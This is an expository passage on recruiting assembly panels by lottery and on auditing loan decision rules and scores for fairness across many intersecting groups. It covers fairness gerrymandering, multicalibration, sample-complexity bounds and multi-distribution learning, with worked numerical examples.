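Another reply to Spada and Peixoto is to defend assemblies without claiming that they are statistically representative. According to Germann, many scholars of deliberation hold that a good discussion needs every initial viewpoint to be present, but not in exact proportion. Research on collective intelligence also indicates that diverse groups can make better decisions, although Spada and Peixoto caution that this depends on the problem and on what counts as diversity.

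Diversity is also easier to achieve than proportional representation, because a group can be badly underrepresented among the volunteers and still have members on the panel. In the example with public meetings, the people who dislike them are half the population but only 12.5 percent of the volunteers. A random panel of 100 volunteers includes 12 or 13 of them on average, enough to make their case although they would lose the vote. The chance that it includes none is less than one in 500,000.

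The reply is weaker for small groups that rarely accept. Suppose a group makes up 3 percent of the population and its members accept a quarter as often as the average person. The group then makes up 0.75 percent of the volunteers, and a panel of 100 includes none of its members in about 47 percent of draws. Organisers can fix this with a quota, but only if they know the group exists and can find volunteers from it. Diversity alone also does not satisfy the public. In Germann's experiment, respondents rated assemblies with too many opponents lower even though those assemblies had members from both sides.

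Spada and Peixoto suggest two further aims that don't depend on a match with the population. One is to include people whom an earlier process left out. The organisers of a 2014 assembly for Vancouver's Grandview-Woodland area recruited with renters in mind, because an earlier planning process had failed to recruit them. The other aim is to stop organised minorities from taking over. When the White House let people vote on questions for President Obama in 2009, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a lobby group. A lottery makes this harder because campaigners can't select themselves.

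Low acceptance weakens that protection too. Suppose an organised group makes up 1 percent of the population, and all of its members accept an invitation, while 4 percent of everyone else do. The group then makes up about 20 percent of the volunteers and would hold about 20 seats on a panel of 100. That is well short of a majority, but far more than the one seat that would match its share of the population.

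## Checking a decision rule for fairness to many groups

An assembly's panel can be skewed on features for which the organisers set no quotas. Similarly, a decision rule may harm a group that an auditor checking it for fairness didn't think to compare. Uniform convergence is more useful for the auditor than for panels, because one sample of past cases can cover billions of groups if the auditor accepts a looser standard for small groups than for large ones.

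### Fairness gerrymandering

A bank has a new rule for granting or refusing loans. An auditor applies it to past borrowers who repaid, and counts a wrongful refusal for each one the rule would have turned away. The population is everybody who repaid a loan from the bank. The check can't cover people the bank refused in the past, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

Suppose that each combination of sex and age makes up a quarter of the population, and that the rule wrongly refuses these shares:

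| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Men | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who compares women with men, and then young with old, can find that a decision rule refuses 20 percent of each group, even though it refuses two in five young women and no young men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a rule that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but all or none of each combination.

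Checking every pair of attributes isn't enough either. Suppose three yes/no attributes each split the population in half, independently of one another, and the rule refuses everybody who has an odd number of them. Every group defined by one or two attributes has a refusal rate of 50 percent, but each of the eight full combinations has a rate of 0 or 100 percent. The same construction works with any number of attributes.

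This harm can be unintentional. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which common methods for making rules fairer often equalised treatment on single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

The auditor can't require equal rates in every possible group, however, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect rule is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. That group plays the same role as the feature "belongs to this sample" did for panels, so the auditor must again fix a family of groups in advance.

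### How many cases the check needs

Each group g in the family gives one feature to match, whether a person belongs to g and was wrongly refused by the rule. If the family is a list of M groups, the union bound applies as before, so 5,133 cases are enough to cover all conjunctions of 20 yes/no attributes to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent probability.

If the family is infinite, its VC dimension d replaces the count of groups. Looking only at wrongful refusals can't increase d. If the new features can pick out every subset of some set of people, the rule must have wrongly refused everyone in that set, because the features contain nobody else. Within the set, the feature for g has the same members as g, so the original groups can pick out every subset too. The required sample is therefore still of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

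This assumes that the bank fixed its rule without looking at the sample. If the bank used the same cases to choose the rule from a class of VC dimension d′, the guarantee has to cover every pair of a group and a rule from that class. Kearns and colleagues show that the sample size is then of order (d + d′)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the guarantee depends on group size

The auditor wants to know the rate of wrongful refusals within a group. This rate is the share of the population that is in the group and wrongly refused, divided by the group's share of the population. An error of 5 percentage points in the first share is too large for a small group, because the division magnifies it. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, it becomes an error of 500 points in the rate.

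Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A rule passes if this weighted gap is below a fixed limit for every group in the family. With a limit of 0.02, the standard looks like this:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap in rates that passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 10% | 20 points |
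| 5% | 40 points |
| 2.5% | 80 points |

The young women in the first table have a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the rule fails. But if the overall rate is 20 percent, the rule could refuse every member of a group that makes up 2.5 percent of the population and still pass.

To calculate a weighted gap, the auditor needs the group's share, the share that is in the group and wrongly refused, and the overall rate r. If each estimate is within ε of its true value, the weighted gap is accurate to within (2 + r)ε. At r = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is 2.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish the young women's gap of 5 points from zero. Achieving this accuracy for all the conjunctions of 20 attributes takes 131,772 cases.

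Without the weighting, the sample must contain enough members of each group. To estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points in every conjunction that makes up at least 1 percent of the population, the auditor needs about 5,133 cases from each conjunction, or more than 513,300 in total. As with relative error, the auditor can't drop the minimum share. Some researchers do define fairness between individuals, but Kearns and colleagues note that achieving it seems to require extra assumptions, for example about how repayment depends on people's attributes.

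### Scores that mean the same in every group

Many lenders use a score for the probability of repayment instead of a yes/no rule. A score is calibrated if 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other value. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) notes that if half the population has a positive outcome, a score of 0.5 for everybody is perfectly calibrated.

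A calibrated score can also be wrong for whole groups. Suppose half the people with a score of 0.7 live in a city and repay 80 percent of the time, and the other half live in the country and repay 60 percent of the time. The score is right on average, but too low for the city residents and too high for the country residents. Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires the score to be calibrated within every group in a given family.

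Shabat and colleagues check each combination of a group and a score value separately, and ignore combinations that are too rare. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, each containing at least a tenth of the population, and a score with ten values, each given to at least a tenth of every group. That makes 10,000 combinations, each containing at least 1 percent of the population. By the union bound, 2,580 cases from each combination are enough to estimate all the repayment rates to within 5 percentage points. The whole sample must therefore have about 258,000 cases, plus roughly a tenth more in case some combinations have fewer cases than expected by chance. For a million groups, the sample must have about 396,000 cases before adding that margin.

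In general, their sample size grows with 1/(ε²sq), where s is the smallest group share and q is the smallest share of a group that receives a given score value. They prove that this dependence can't be improved. The bound from the original work on multicalibration grew with 1/(ε³(sq)^1.5) and applied to only one algorithm. In the example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the required sample falls from 8,000,000 to 40,000.

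Weighting each gap by size greatly reduces the number of cases the check needs. For each score value, the auditor multiplies the absolute gap between the score and the repayment rate by the share of the population that is in the group and has that score. The sum of these products is the group's error, and the multicalibration error is the largest group error. With ten score values, a group's error is a sum of ten absolute values, which equals the largest total obtainable by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each signed term. There are 2¹⁰ ways to choose the signs, so 1,000 groups give 1,024,000 features with values between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality needs four times as many cases for this interval as for values between 0 and 1, so the union bound gives 14,023 cases for an error of 0.05. Okoroafor (2026) proves the general version in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration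 with an ERM Oracle*. For a score with m values and groups of VC dimension d, a sample of order (d + m)/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

### Building a multicalibrated score

Building a good score takes more cases than checking one. The table gives the order of the sample size, without constants or logarithms.

| Task | Order | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration without groups | 1/ε² | 400 |
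| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| Multicalibration, algorithms of 2022 and 2023 | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, results of 2025 and 2026 | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that every method needs on the order of 1/ε³ cases once the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, even if it grows very slowly. The best previous lower bound was 1/ε^2.5, and it covered only scores that are a fixed function of a person's data. In the proof, borrowers come in about 1/ε equally common types, and the repayment rate rises from type to type by amounts the learner doesn't know. Requiring calibration on a small family of groups forces the score to be close to the true rate for nearly every type. Estimating one rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, and there are about 1/ε rates to estimate, which gives the 1/ε³ total.

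The first method to reach the 1/ε³ rate sets each person's score partly at random, so the same applicant could get different scores on different days. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method that reaches the same rate with fixed scores. Earlier methods with fixed scores needed far more cases.

### Finding the worst-treated group

The guarantee covers every group in the family, but the auditor still has to find the one with the largest gap. With 100 yes/no attributes, 22,711 cases are enough to match all 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions to within 5 points, but no computer could check that many conjunctions one by one. The auditor can skip groups too small to exceed the weighted limit, but too many may remain. If 99 percent of people have each attribute, independently of the others, then each of the 2¹⁰⁰ conjunctions that require only yes answers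 contains more than a third of the population.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a cleverer search can't always succeed either. Finding a badly treated group amounts to predicting the rule's decisions from people's attributes. Suppose the rule refuses all young women and all older men, who together make up half the population. Someone who guesses that the rule refuses young women and accepts everybody else is right 75 percent of the time. In general, if a rule refuses half the population, guessing that it refuses exactly the members of a group with an above-average refusal rate is right with probability one half plus twice the group's weighted gap. A fast way to find the worst-treated group would therefore also find the group that best predicts the decisions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can always find that group when the groups are defined by conjunctions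 or by points systems.

These results concern the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups defined by points systems on 18 protected attributes in a dataset about communities and crime, and trained rules with roughly equal error rates across the groups they could find. Anybody can confirm that a group found this way is badly treated by counting cases, but a badly treated group may still exist when the search finds none.

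The search is harder for scores. Okoroafor shows that, for some families of groups, approximating the multicalibration error closely is NP-hard even though finding the worst group for a single weighted feature is quick. The difficulty comes from the plus and minus signs. A score with ten values requires 1,024 quick searches, and one with 30 values requires more than a billion. There are two cheaper options:

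- Fewer than 4m searches give an estimate that may be too low by a factor of √m. For ten values, that means fewer than 40 searches and a factor of 3.2.
- The auditor can apply a stricter standard, swap multicalibration, which looks for the worst group separately at each score value. This takes only 2m searches, but the sample grows to order md/ε². With d = 20, m = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 80,000 cases instead of 12,000, before constants and logarithms.

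Limits on computation can also raise the number of cases needed to build a score. If the learner can't list the groups and can only run a moderate number of searches for the best one, Okoroafor's method needs on the order of d/ε³ cases, where earlier methods of this type needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A learner with unlimited computing power needs 1/ε³ + d/ε². For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 3.2 million cases for Okoroafor's method and 168,000 for the learner with unlimited computing power. For d in a range that starts at about 1/ε, no method that relies on such searches can match the unlimited learner's sample size.

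### Drawing from each group on purpose

The bank could collect cases from each group separately instead of taking one random sample from everybody, an approach studied in multi-distribution learning. The learner chooses which of M groups to sample next and aims for a single rule whose error in its worst group is within ε of the best possible. Groups are not weighted by size, so a group with 1 percent of the population counts as much as one with 50 percent.

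Learning a separate rule for each of the M groups requires on the order of dM/ε² cases, where d is now the VC dimension of the class of rules. For d = 20, M = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 800,000 cases. In 2022 Haghtalab and colleagues reduced the number to (d + M)/ε² + dM/ε, or 88,000. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhan and colleagues removed the last term. The remaining bound, 48,000 in this example, matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently came close to the same bound.

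Zhang and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes rules and an opponent shifts weight to the groups where those rules do badly, so most new cases come from those groups. The result is a mixture of rules, and the bank would pick one at random for each applicant. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the bank must use a single rule from the class, the number of cases needed in the worst case is again of order dM/ε², which is no better than learning each group separately.

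*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) multiplies the bound by ε + ν, where ν is the best achievable error in the worst group. If ν is 0.05, the 48,000 cases fall to 4,800. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) assume that one rule in the class is the best possible for every group and that, for any kind of applicant, it is wrong at most a fixed fraction of the time, such as a quarter. For a single group, this assumption reduces the sample from order d/ε² to d/ε. With M groups, they prove that the order is at least d/ε + M × min(1/ε², d/ε), which is 40,400 cases in the example, compared with 2,400 if it were (d + M)/ε. The M/ε² term arises because the learner has to check that the shared rule works in each group, and telling an error rate of 25 percent from one of 30 percent takes on the order of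 1/ε² cases from that group. The only way to avoid this term is to learn each group separately.

### Why M groups can cost log M or M

The size of a single random sample needed to cover M groups grows with log M, while sampling each group separately takes on the order of M/ε² cases in total. The two results don't conflict because they bound errors in different quantities. Suppose 20 groups of equal size divide the population, and the auditor wants an error of at most 5 points with 95 percent probability. The union bound gives 1,337 cases. If the auditor draws them from the whole population, the sample estimates, to within 5 points, the share of the population that is in each group and wrongly refused. Each group makes up only 5 percent of the population, so an error of 5 points in that share leaves the rate of wrong refusals within the group almost entirely unknown. If the auditor draws 1,337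 cases from every group, 26,740 in total, the estimated rate within each group is accurate to within 5 points.

The logarithm appears in both designs, but the factor of 20 appears only in the second, because a case from one group provides no information about the refusal rate in another.

The same conversion works for learning. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that one random sample of order (d + d′)/ε² is enough to compete with the best rule in every group, where d and d′ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules. Earlier methods that search for a group and rule instead of listing all pairs needed about 1/ε³. The guarantee is again weighted by group size, so an error of ε within every group of share at least s requires a sample of order (d + d′)/(s²ε²). If each person belongs to only a few groups and these can be listed, another method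 needs only 1/(sε²). For M = 100 separate groups of equal size, s is 0.01 and 1/(sε²) equals M/ε².

When groups overlap, a random sample can be much smaller than the number of groups suggests. If 20 independent attributes each split the population in half, a person belongs on average to 10 of the 20 groups "has attribute j", and each case helps with all the groups it belongs to. For every conjunction of attributes with a share of at least one sixteenth, an error of 5 points within the group takes about 16 × 5,133, or 82,128 cases, plus a margin for chance. The sample size here depends mainly on the size of the smallest group and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Multi-distribution learning treats the groups as unrelated sources of data, so its bounds don't rely on such overlap.

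Sampling deliberately from a group is better when the group is rare and the auditor can find its members. Estimating the refusal rate in one group of 1 percent to within 5 points takes 738 cases from that group, but about 73,800 from the population at large. However, the most efficient methods of deliberate sampling collect more cases repeatedly as they learn which groups are difficult, which may be slow when each case takes months to complete. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies learners that must collect their cases in a limited number of rounds. A sample drawn from a list of groups also has no guarantee for a combination missing from the list, while a random sample covers every large group in the family, listed or not.
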